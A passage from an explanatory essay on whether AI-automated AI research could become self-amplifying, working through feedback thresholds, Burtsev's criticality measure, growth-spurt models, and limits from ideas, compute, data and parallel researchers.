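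The threshold depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses for all of training, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If it improves only 1.5-fold, the lower estimate for small models, the threshold rises above 40%. Two of the economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the model. A lack of taste would weaken this link, because more capable agents would speed up only part of the research.

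### What a doubled pace implies

METR published its assessment of Anthropic two months after the economists' paper. A doubled pace might seem to show that the company has passed the threshold, but a loop below the threshold can also double the pace. Suppose each point of progress leads to half a point more through AI's help. The half point leads to a quarter, and so on:

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

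If outside inputs keep growing at their usual rate, progress eventually becomes twice as fast as it would be without feedback, and then stops speeding up. At the economists' estimate of about 0.6, the sum is roughly 2.4. The model can therefore account for METR's finding without self-sustaining acceleration, even if AI caused all the extra speed. If growth in experimental compute caused much of it, as Tadepalli argues, the feedback could be even weaker.

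Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar threshold with a different model and draws the general conclusion that rapid growth is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. His measure is

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

where *a* is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, *χ* is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and integration, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains amplify over successive development cycles if *R* is above one and fade if it is below. More money or computing power can make progress faster without changing *R*, since in his basic model it speeds up both the feedback and the approach of harder problems.

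A company could even cross the threshold without its AI becoming more inventive. If *a* is 0.9, *χ* is 0.5 and *σ* is 0.6, then *R* is 0.75. If the company gets better at checking and using what its agents produce, raising *χ* to 0.8, *R* rises to 1.2. Perhaps nobody would notice at first, because the amplification starts slowly and each improvement has to pass through a full development cycle before it helps with the next.

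METR looked at a single company, which Burtsev's model suggests may be too narrow. For example, each gain at either of two rival companies might lead to a further 0.7 gains at the same company and 0.4 at the other, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the two together would, because each gain would lead to 1.1 more in total.

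Burtsev also expects self-amplification to end within any fixed approach to AI, because *σ* rises as the remaining improvements become harder. A major scientific or architectural advance could prolong the process. On this account, a loop can start without deep new ideas but may need them to continue.

### When only part of the work speeds up

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will almost certainly help with some parts of model training more than others, and that this will probably cause "growth spurts". In one version of their model, overall efficiency *A* depends on two components whose computing costs add up:

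1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂

AI improves only *A*₂. If each component starts at 1, the total cost is 2. Raising *A*₂ a hundredfold cuts its cost to 0.01 and the total to 1.01, so overall efficiency rises by a factor of only 2/1.01, or 1.98. At the start, a 1% rise in *A*₂ raises *A* by 0.5%. After the hundredfold improvement, the same 1% rise increases *A* by only about 0.01%, so the feedback has nearly vanished.

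*A*₁ can stand for the part that needs new ideas, though the economists don't define it that way. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, and less where results are hard to check, such as designing new architectures. During the spurt, an observer would see rapid gains and might conclude that ideas don't matter. The shortage of ideas would appear only after AI had dealt with most of *A*₂.

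New ideas would also become more valuable as the spurt ended. At the start, doubling *A*₁ would have raised overall efficiency by a third. After the hundredfold rise in *A*₂, the same doubling would raise it by 98%, from 0.99 to about 1.96, while doubling *A*₂ would add only about 0.5%. A company would then have good reason to move all its researchers to *A*₁, so progress might slow without stopping.

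The spurt might also produce the missing idea. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an advanced system built only to raise benchmark scores could come across something more general, such as an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples. Some components also have a limit that doesn't depend on progress in the others. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

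### Telling a shortage of ideas from other limits

A shortage of ideas is only one of the things that could slow AI progress. Interviewees mentioned limits on compute in 11 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, and limits on data in five. METR foresaw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic for the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding.

New ideas may be getting harder to find across industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, which found that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate. AI seems to follow the same pattern, since its algorithms improved about threefold a year while research effort also grew about threefold. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR as having observed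 no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

Unlike a lack of creativity in AI, this limit also affects people. Researchers can tell the two apart by giving people and agents the same problem and tools. If both stall, the problem has become harder. If people keep finding improvements after the agents have stopped, as in the NanoGPT experiment, the agents lack ideas.

Experimental compute also limits research, since a good idea is of little use until someone can test it. How much this matters depends on whether extra labour can replace compute. In Greenblatt's equation, ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as fast. If every experiment needed a fixed amount of both, ten times the labour with the same compute would add nothing. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of labour and compute to try to determine which case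 is closer to the truth, but Cunningham and colleagues call the results inconclusive.

The economists propose an experiment in which a company gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. How a team uses extra compute would also indicate whether it lacks ideas. A team with good experiments waiting would make faster progress, while one short of ideas would run minor variations, and fewer of its tests would succeed.

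The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and other work outside its final training runs, so the company evidently had plenty it wanted to try. But a lab can run short of compute partly because its researchers lack taste, or skill at choosing experiments, and so waste runs. If a team given an expert's ranking of its planned experiments made the same progress with half the compute, a lack of taste was part of what had limited its progress.

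A shortage of training compute can also limit how much good ideas improve capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*, where *T* is training compute. With *T* at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it again to 200 adds nothing until *T* grows. A company could check for this limit by retesting rejected methods in larger models. If many of them now worked, the company had lacked compute rather than ideas. The limit might also partly reflect habit, since researchers who expect bigger compute budgets every year have little reason to look for methods that suit small ones.

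Money can relieve a shortage of compute more easily than a shortage of ideas. More capable models earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. Limited power supplies and local opposition may slow this. The economists cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data is harder to separate from ideas. One company scientist told Field and colleagues that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". A developer could test this by improving the data with the training method fixed, then trying new methods with the data fixed, much as Patel and Han did with past years' designs and datasets. If only the new data helped, data would be the limit. But working out how to make better data also takes ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that people are only beginning to learn how to build good tasks for reinforcement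 learning, and that AI could help design them. A shortage of such tasks may therefore be partly due to a lack of ideas.

The remaining limit is on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that, soon after AI can do AI research, companies will be able to run vastly more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers, and that progress will become much faster. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, replies that two teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work, learn from each other's results and combine them.

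Some work also has to happen in order. If a project needs ten week-long experiments and each depends on the one before, it takes ten weeks however many chips the company owns. Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work together, and Trammell cites Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents as an example. If such tools improve as fast as the supply of automated researchers grows, the usual models of an intelligence explosion still hold; if they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely.

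Trammell's limit overlaps with a shortage of ideas, because copies of one model tend to think alike. He suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human teams, but says AI teams are much less varied today.

He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a problem such as speeding up NanoGPT, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Varying the time as well would help identify why progress stalls. If a hundred agents achieve little in one day but ten agents do well in ten days, the work is hard to divide or has to happen in order. If both groups stop at the same point, and adding a different company's model lets them make progress again, the agents were probably repeating each other's ideas.
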